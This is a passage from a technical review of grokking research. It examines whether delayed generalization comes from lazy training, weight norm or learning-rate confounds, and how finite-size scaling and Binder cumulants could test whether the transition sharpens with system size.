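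These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a preferred norm. If the delay were only the time weight decay needs to lower the norm, two networks with the same initial weights, learning rate and weight decay should take equally long to generalize, whatever their output scale. These results and the cases of grokking in which the norm rises make it unlikely that the initial norm matters in its own right.

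The evidence for laziness in the MNIST experiments depends partly on whether the network's initial output was subtracted. Kumar and colleagues describe this subtraction as part of their method. If they used it on MNIST, a random function left over from initialization could not have caused the delay at larger α, and laziness would be a more likely cause. Training the same network with and without the subtraction would test this directly.

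Kumar and colleagues also tested how the output scale α interacts with weight decay λ. Their network grokked after a long delay at α = 0.5 and λ = 1. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. In their interpretation, weight decay pushes a network out of the kernel regime by forcing its NTK to change, while a larger output scale keeps it in that regime longer.

### The learning rate changes too

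Singh and colleagues object that the learning rate alone could produce these trends. Kumar and colleagues set the learning rate to η₀/α², a rule that suits squared loss and plain gradient descent. But grokking experiments on transformers normally use AdamW and cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability given to the correct answer.

Write the scaled output as h = αf. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

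∇L = α · (∂L/∂h) · ∇f.

Under plain gradient descent, this factor of α multiplies a second one from h = αf, so the output moves α² times as fast, and the rule returns it to its original speed.

For cross-entropy, ∂L/∂h is p − y, where p contains the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Its entries always lie between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gradient grows roughly in proportion to α rather than α². The optimizer then removes even that. AdamW's update, apart from weight decay, is

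Δw ≈ −η m/√v,

where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by α multiplies both m and √v by α, so α cancels. The size of the step depends on η and hardly at all on α.

Under AdamW, dividing η by α² therefore makes the steps 44 times larger at α = 0.15 and four times smaller at α = 2, without compensating for anything. It also changes the weight decay, because AdamW shrinks the weights by ηλw at each step. Singh and colleagues found that raising either the learning rate or λ while holding the other fixed made their transformers generalize sooner. A sweep over α with this rule changes both the step size and the weight decay per step, in the direction that produces the reported trend.

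The same calculation gives a different reading of the experiment that set α against weight decay. If Kumar and colleagues used AdamW and the η₀/α² rule there too, the settings were:

| α | λ | Learning rate η | Decay per step ηλ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4η₀ | 4η₀ | Long |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4η₀ | 20η₀ | None |
| 1.4 | 5 | 0.51η₀ | 2.6η₀ | Long again |

Raising α to 1.4 reduced the decay per step below its original value. If the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), that reduction would have brought it back even if α had no effect on laziness.

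When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.001 for every output scale α, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. They attribute this to temperature. Multiplying the outputs by α before converting them to probabilities is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/α, so a larger α makes the same network's predictions more confident.

The reversal is strong evidence that the transformer sweep did not isolate laziness, but it doesn't show that larger output scales make transformers less lazy. Singh and colleagues chose a fixed learning rate so that the weight updates would be comparable across α. In the theory of lazy training, as α grows, the outputs should keep changing at the same speed while the weights move less.

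Under AdamW, a step of size η moves the output by an amount proportional to αη, so keeping the output speed constant requires a learning rate of η₀/α. Keeping the decay per step constant as well requires raising λ in proportion to α. With a fixed learning rate, a larger α makes the outputs change faster, so the sweep by Singh and colleagues also changes more than laziness.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition with a range of α values. They divided the learning rate by α, which suits AdamW better than dividing by α². As α increased, the changes in the training and test curves became less correlated, and above α = 1 the correlation was negative, which is a sign of grokking. So the delay can grow with α even with this learning rate scaling. But if λ stayed the same, the decay per step still fell as 1/α, which alone would lengthen the delay.

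For squared loss and plain gradient descent, theory gives a clearer answer. With an output scale added to the formula of Tian for the error that weight decay leaves, the fraction left along a direction with eigenvalue μ is

λ/(α²μ + λ).

A larger output scale α lets the readout fit the labels with smaller weights, so weight decay leaves a smaller error. When the weight decay strength λ is small, this error falls as 1/α², and so does the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. A larger α therefore slows late feature learning, unless weight decay is so strong that the readout can't fit the labels. AdamW largely cancels this effect because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so there is no general reason to expect the trend from plain gradient descent to carry over.

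The objection matters less for Kumar and colleagues' MNIST results. Liu and colleagues used AdamW on MNIST, but with AdamW the η₀/α² rule would multiply the step size by 100 million at α = 0.0001. A network could hardly train with that multiplier unless η₀ was tiny, so Kumar and colleagues presumably ran their sweep with plain gradient descent, for which the rule is correct.

### Do the digits count as grokking?

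Chou and colleagues go further and call the MNIST result spurious. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, they repeated the experiment with 1,000 images and s = 6, training for 200,000 passes through the data. Test accuracy rose late, but only to about 80%, whereas they say a support vector machine easily reaches nearly 98% on the same task.

That comparison is probably unfair. They don't say how many training images were used to get the 98%, but it is typical of a support vector machine trained on all 60,000. With 1,000 images, about 90% would be more usual. A simple method trained on the same data as the network would probably still do better, but by about 10 percentage points rather than 18.

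Their stronger evidence comes from freezing the hidden layers at different points in training and fitting a new, strongly regularized readout to the same images. The accuracy of this linear probe fell before the late rise in test accuracy, and the critical dimension rose, so the features were becoming less useful. During the plateau, the gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network's own readout than for the probe. They conclude that training was damaging the network's features and overfitting its readout, and that the delay came from this unusual training set-up.

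In the kernel regime the features barely change, so the probe's accuracy should have stayed nearly constant. It fell instead, which is evidence against a simple lazy start in this network. The size of the initial output helps explain the fall. Making the weights six times larger multiplies the output of this three-layer network by 216, and cancelling such a large output can require large weight changes that may not preserve useful features.

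Weight decay can't explain the late rise either. Chou and colleagues used η = 0.001, λ = 0.0002 and batches of 200 images, which gives a million steps in total. Over the run, weight decay alone multiplies the weights by e^(−0.2), a reduction of about 18%. It would need about 9 million steps to shrink them from six times their standard size to that size. If the network reached a preferred norm, the gradient of the training loss must have caused most of the change in norm.

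The control experiment by Chou and colleagues can't show whether the large weights caused the delay and the signs of damage. Both disappeared under what they call standard training, but they had reduced s from 6 to 1 and also increased the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000. Almost every theory of grokking predicts that more data shortens the delay. Two further runs would separate the effects, one with large weights and 10,000 images and one with standard weights and 1,000. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that both changes matter. A larger norm raised the test error when the number of images was fixed, and more images lowered it at a fixed large norm.

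"Spurious" is also misleading, because the network did fit its training set early and improve on new images much later, which is grokking by the usual definition. The reanalysis casts doubt on the cause, and in particular on the use of MNIST as an example of a network that first behaves like a fixed kernel and then learns better features.

### Why ordinary grokking is a different case

Transformers grok modular addition even when their initial weights are not enlarged. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the weight norm that suits a network depends on its features. If the network represents the numbers by random vectors, its later layers must handle on the order of p² cases to add modulo p. If it represents them in an orderly way, only about p cases remain, and smaller weights are enough. An initial norm that is reasonable for random features is therefore too large for orderly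 ones.

They illustrated this with a small network that learned ordinary addition from adjustable embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. In their model, once the network has fitted the training data, weight decay reduces the logarithm of the norm of the weights at the constant rate ηλ. This continues until the weights approach the boundary where they are too small to fit the data with disorderly embeddings. The training loss then pushes the embeddings into order, and the network drifts slowly along this boundary until it generalizes. More training data changes the angle of the boundary and shortens the path.

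Measurements on a one-layer transformer partly fit this account. The model's weight norm rose while it memorized the training data, peaked during the plateau and fell below its initial value as it generalized. When Liu and colleagues instead held the norm at 0.8 times its initial value, training and test accuracy improved almost together.

In this transformer, the weight norm becomes large during training, whereas in a lazy start the weights are large from the beginning and hardly need to change. A network whose norm grows substantially while it fits its data may already have changed its features a great deal, which is consistent with this kind of transformer's early departure from its linearization. Showing that large initial weights can cause grokking therefore does not show that ordinary grokking begins in the kernel regime, since the delay in generalization could have different causes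 in different networks.

The same experiments provide little evidence about whether the change is abrupt. Varying s or α changes when test accuracy rises, but testing sharpness requires measuring how long the rise takes relative to the delay. In the sweep by Lyu and colleagues, the formula predicts that the delay grows from about 10 million to 33 million steps as s goes from 1 to 100. If the rise always took the same number of steps, it would become only about three times shorter relative to the delay. The sweep also kept the network at 1,024 hidden units and the table at 97 numbers, so it can't detect a transition that becomes sharp only as the system grows.

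## Whether the change sharpens as the system grows

Much of the disagreement about whether grokking is sharp comes from the fact that different theories send different quantities to infinity.

| Work | What grows | What varies along the horizontal axis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, experiments | Nothing | Output scale α | Delay changes smoothly |
| Bordelon and colleagues | Input dimension and data, at a fixed ratio | Output scale α | Gap between test and training loss changes smoothly |
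| Lyu and colleagues | Initialization scale s, while λ shrinks | Training time divided by (log s)/λ | Step |
| Rubin and colleagues | Width, input dimension and data | Noise, data or width, at equilibrium | Neurons jump between states |
| Montanari and Wang | Input dimension and data, at a fixed ratio | Examples per dimension | Threshold |
| Bi and colleagues | Modulus p, up to 397 | Share of the addition table used for training | Steeper at larger p |

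These results don't contradict each other, because a change can be sharp in one limit and smooth in another. Take many independent copies of the two-weight model u² − v², all with the same large s and weight decay λ. The share of the squared weight that contributes to the output rises from 10% to 90% in a time of 1.51/λ. Adding copies doesn't alter this curve, so the change remains a crossover in the limit of infinitely many copies. But if s goes to infinity and time is measured in units of (log s)/λ, the same curve becomes a step. In the equilibrium theory of Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, only a larger system can sharpen the transition, because the equilibrium doesn't depend on the network's initial weights.

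The result can depend on whether the dimension or the number of training steps goes to infinity first. Suppose a network in Montanari and Wang's setting has enough examples per dimension to find a hidden direction. If the number of steps is fixed and the dimension goes to infinity, the network's overlap with that direction goes to zero, but if the dimension is fixed and training continues, the network finds it. Montanari and Wang define their threshold by taking the dimension to infinity first and then the number of steps.

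### Time axes and accuracy

Most grokking plots have a logarithmic time axis, which compresses late events. On an axis from 1 to 100,000 epochs, a rise from epoch 20,000 to epoch 40,000 takes up 6% of the width, while a fit from epoch 10 to epoch 100 takes up 20%. The rise therefore looks three times as steep as the fit, even though it lasts about 200 times as long.

The same axis can make a long delay look short. If the training loss falls at epoch 7,000 and the test loss at epoch 10,000, the gap is only 3% of the axis's width. Kumar and colleagues warn about this in a plot of networks learning higher-degree polynomials, where a small gap on the right represents a delay of several thousand epochs.

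A logarithmic axis suits the question that Lyu and colleagues ask, because the width of a rise on it depends only on the ratio of the rise's end time to its start time. In the two-weight model, this ratio approaches 1 as s grows. The axis is misleading only if one assumes that a rise that looks narrow takes little time.

Measuring accuracy adds a different distortion. In Kumar and colleagues' modular-addition run without weight decay, training accuracy reached 100% when the training loss was still about 0.06. The test loss had been changing from the start, but test accuracy rose only when the test loss also fell below 0.06, 1,000–2,000 epochs later. Until then, test accuracy was close to zero, so it could not show any worsening. Kumar and colleagues argue that a delay in loss implies a delay in accuracy, but not the reverse.

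The threshold effect can be large. An example's margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. If the average margin on test examples rises steadily from −1 to 1 over 10,000 epochs, and individual margins have a standard deviation of 0.05 around that average, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% in about 640 epochs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same climb takes 6,400 epochs.

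A test that compares systems of different sizes can also mislead if the spread of margins differs between them. If margins became more alike as systems grew, accuracy would rise more and more steeply even though the average margin rose as gradually as before. In the limit of large size, accuracy would then jump abruptly without any collective change inside the network.

Averaging over runs can make a sharp change look gradual. If 50 networks each jump instantly from 0% to 100% accuracy, at times spread evenly between epochs 10,000 and 20,000, their average accuracy takes about 8,000 epochs to climb from 10% to 90%. Measuring sharpness therefore requires timing the rise in each run before averaging.

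### Finite-size scaling

Finite-size scaling is the standard method in physics for telling a crossover from a transition using systems that are all finite. Let L be the size of the system, x the control parameter and m the order parameter. Near a continuous transition at x_c, up to an overall factor that depends on L, the curves for different sizes have the same shape:

m(x, L) ≈ F((x − x_c)·L^(1/ν)),

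where F is a smooth function and ν is a constant. The curve is smooth at every finite size, but the width of the change shrinks as L^(−1/ν). If ν = 1, doubling the size halves the width. In a crossover, the width stops shrinking.

Fluctuations provide another test, because distant parts of a large system fluctuate together near a transition. Far from one, they fluctuate independently and their fluctuations mostly cancel. *Finite-size effects and scaling properties of chiral and baryon-number fluctuations* (2025) gives an example from nuclear physics, in which one measure of fluctuations grows as L^(9/2) near the critical point, where L is the system's size, but doesn't depend on L far from it. Doubling L near the critical point therefore multiplies the measure by about 23.

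To locate the transition, physicists often use the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over many samples of the system. In a hot magnet, the magnetization m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and so U = 0. In a cold magnet, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U = 2/3. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) uses the same two values as guides. A larger magnet comes closer to 0 on the hot side and closer to 2/3 on the cold side, so the curves for different sizes cross in between. At a continuous transition, the fluctuations have the same pattern at every size, so all the curves pass through nearly the same point.

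In practice the crossings drift slightly with size, as *1/9 Magnetization Plateau in a Classical Kagome Ising Ferromagnet* (2026) explains, so one has to extrapolate them. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the lack of a common crossing can indicate a crossover, while a deep minimum in U indicates a first-order transition. The minimum arises because different samples are in different states. If m is large in a tenth of the samples and close to zero in the rest, U is about 1 − 1/(3 × 0.1) = −2.3.

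### A test on the addition table

Bi and colleagues applied these methods to small transformers learning addition modulo p. They used p as the system size because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the network or its training settings. The control parameter was the share of the addition table used for training.

To compute their order parameter, they took the network's features on held-out examples, divided the variance along the five leading directions by the variance along the other 123, and took the logarithm. If the variance were spread evenly over all 128 directions, the value would be log(5/123) = −3.2. If the leading five held 99% of it, the value would be 4.6. They averaged the order parameter over the end of each run.

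The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and training shares from 15% to 80%, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The order parameter rose more steeply for larger primes, and the Binder curves crossed at a training share of about 39%. In a finer sweep with six primes from 149 to 397, the curves crossed at about 42%, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 5.7 to 1.9 percentage points. The curves for subtraction and multiplication also crossed on the coarse grid.

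To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues measured how much the order parameter varied between seeds and recorded the peak variation for each prime. They fitted the peaks with a power law, which grows without limit, and with the curve 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits by AIC, a score that combines squared error with a penalty for each adjustable constant. Both curves have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on the error. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the main sweep and by 16.8 in the finer one. Over six primes, a difference of 16.8 means the squared error of the leveling-off curve was about 16 times the power law's.

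This is good evidence against that curve, but it doesn't rule out a crossover. The curve 1 − e^(−bp) can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the variation grew faster than that at first and leveled off beyond p = 397, the power law would still fit better, even though the change was a crossover. The data can't exclude this because the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against one simple alternative.

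The Binder crossings are also weaker evidence here than in a magnet, where the curves must cross because they separate towards different values on the two sides of the transition. If an order parameter's average is far from zero, U is close to 2/3 on both sides, so the curves need not separate in this way. For example, a spread of 10% around the average gives U = 0.65 whatever the average is. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual limiting values don't apply and rely only on the curves sharing a crossing.

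A more practical problem is that the larger primes got fewer passes through their training data. Each run had up to 40,000 steps of 512 examples, whatever the value of p. With 40% of the table used for training, that is more than 10,000 passes for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. The time to generalize grows steeply as the training share falls, so the boundary could partly mark where networks ran out of training. Training several times longer at the largest primes would show whether the boundary moves.

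It is still unclear whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In the main sweep, the minimum of U extrapolated to about zero for infinite p, which suggests a continuous transition. In the finer sweep, it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order one. But a first-order transition should also split the seeds into two groups near the boundary, and their distribution had only one peak.

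### Avalanches in the gradients

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looked for a transition during training instead of at its end. The method is based on a model of earthquakes. Wang places all the weights on a random graph unrelated to the network's own connections. Every weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbors. This can push the neighbors over the same threshold, so that they pass on gradient too, for up to 20 rounds. The size of this avalanche is the number of times a weight passes on gradient.

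Wang then compares networks of different sizes and fits

largest avalanche ∝ (number of weights)^δ,

where the exponent δ is called the effective dimension. The task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, and the networks had between 81 and 2,001 weights. Before the networks learned the task, δ was 0.90, and afterwards it was 1.20. From the smallest network to the largest, the avalanche therefore grew about 18-fold before learning and 47-fold after it. Wang calls this a phase transition, but reports that δ changed continuously.

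That continuity is not evidence for a crossover either. The networks learned XOR at different times, between epochs 12 and 134, so at any epoch in this window the fit mixes networks that have learned the task with networks that haven't. The result would look gradual even if every network changed instantly. A more basic problem is that each value of δ is computed from networks of all sizes together. No size has its own δ, so we can't test whether the change in δ gets steeper as the networks grow.

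The crossing of δ = 1, which Wang treats as the critical point, can be explained more simply by how avalanches are set up. Every avalanche starts with a tenth of the weights, so its size is roughly proportional to the number of weights, which puts δ near 1. Random gradients gave δ = 0.99, and any movement from 0.90 to 1.20 has to pass through 1. The XOR networks also trained on all four inputs, so there was no test set and delayed generalization could not appear.

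A companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), repeats the measurement on transformers that do grok addition modulo 59, with time measured relative to the moment each one generalized. It finds that δ fell from 1.12 to 0.92. The XOR paper describes this result as identical to its own, although δ moved in the opposite direction. Removing the avalanches' influence on training changed δ by up to 0.14 in the transformers, a large part of the 0.20 drop.

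### Generalization time over 297 runs

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The sweep covered 384 combinations of width, data, learning rate η and weight decay λ. For the 297 runs that reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps, the best fit for the time to generalize was

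time ∝ width^(−0.27) × (training share)^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64).

Doubling the training data cut the time to generalization by a factor of about four, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of this time, measured as the point when test accuracy passed 95%. It is smooth in every variable, but it doesn't give how long the rise in accuracy took.

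The exponents for η and λ are smaller in magnitude than the −1 expected if weight decay alone sets the delay. One likely reason is that a quarter of the combinations used 97% of the table for training, and at that fraction networks generalize with little or no delay. One of these combinations took about 1,060 steps, less than a third of the time weight decay would need to shrink the weights by a factor of e.

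Kataria also reports a sharp boundary near λ = 1. Nearly all networks generalized at or above this value, but fewer than 60% did at λ = 0.1. The sweep included only four values of λ, each about three times the last, so it can't show how abrupt the change is. The fitted formula and the limit on training steps are enough to produce such a boundary. According to the formula, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 makes generalization about 4.4 times slower, so any network that needs more than about 34,000 steps at λ = 1 would not generalize before training ended at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below the boundary, but in one configuration with λ = 0.1 all five seeds generalized, after about 13,000 steps on average.

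### A test of the lazy-to-rich account

These three studies don't test the lazy-to-rich account. None of them varied the initialization scale s or the output scale α. (The α in Wang's papers is the share of a gradient that a weight passes on.) They also didn't measure the NTK or compare a network with its linearization. A sharp boundary in the amount of data would be equally consistent with a network that starts in the kernel regime and one that learns features from the first step. Kumar and colleagues and *Tracing the Path to Grokking* varied the scale, but they measured the delay, not whether the rise sharpens with system size.

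A proper test would vary laziness and system size together. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial model is a good place to start, because it groks without weight decay and one can calculate its features exactly. The input dimension D would be the system size, and the number of examples and the width would grow in proportion to it.

The experimenter should hold s²α/D constant within each size sweep, rather than α alone, and repeat the sweep at several values of this ratio. To fit the target, the second moment M of the weights has to grow along the hidden direction β\* by a factor of 1 + D/(s²αε), where ε is the curvature of the activation function. At fixed s and α, increasing D would therefore make training richer as well as the system larger. Reaching each ratio once with a large s and once with a large α would show whether laziness or the weight norm matters. Four ratios, five values of D and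 20 seeds make 400 runs for each of the two methods, about as many as in Kataria's sweep.

Each run needs two order parameters. One is the learned share of the target, αε·β\*ᵀ(M − M₀)β\*/D², where M₀ is the initial value of M. It is 0 at the start and 1 when the network has learned the target. The other is the distance between the current NTK and the initial one, ignoring overall size. Training the linearized network from the same start would show whether the early fit happens in the kernel regime.

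For each run, one would divide the time the learned share takes to climb from 10% to 90% by the time it takes to reach 50%. The change during training is sharp if this ratio goes to zero as D grows, and a crossover in system size if the ratio levels off above zero. The range of sizes has to be wide because the ratio could fall very slowly. For example, if a network escapes from a saddle and its squared overlap with the hidden direction grows exponentially from 1/D before saturating, the ratio is about 0.95 at D = 100 and still 0.48 at D = 10,000. Over a range as narrow as Bi and colleagues' primes, that decline would be hard to distinguish from levelling off.

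Adding weight decay and raising s at fixed D would test whether the sharp switch that Lyu and colleagues describe appears in the same model, although applying their theorems would require a homogeneous activation function such as h². Repeating the size sweep on modular addition would show whether the answer also holds for the task best known for grokking. In that sweep, each network should train on the full training set at every step until it generalizes, so that a fixed limit on training can't create a boundary.
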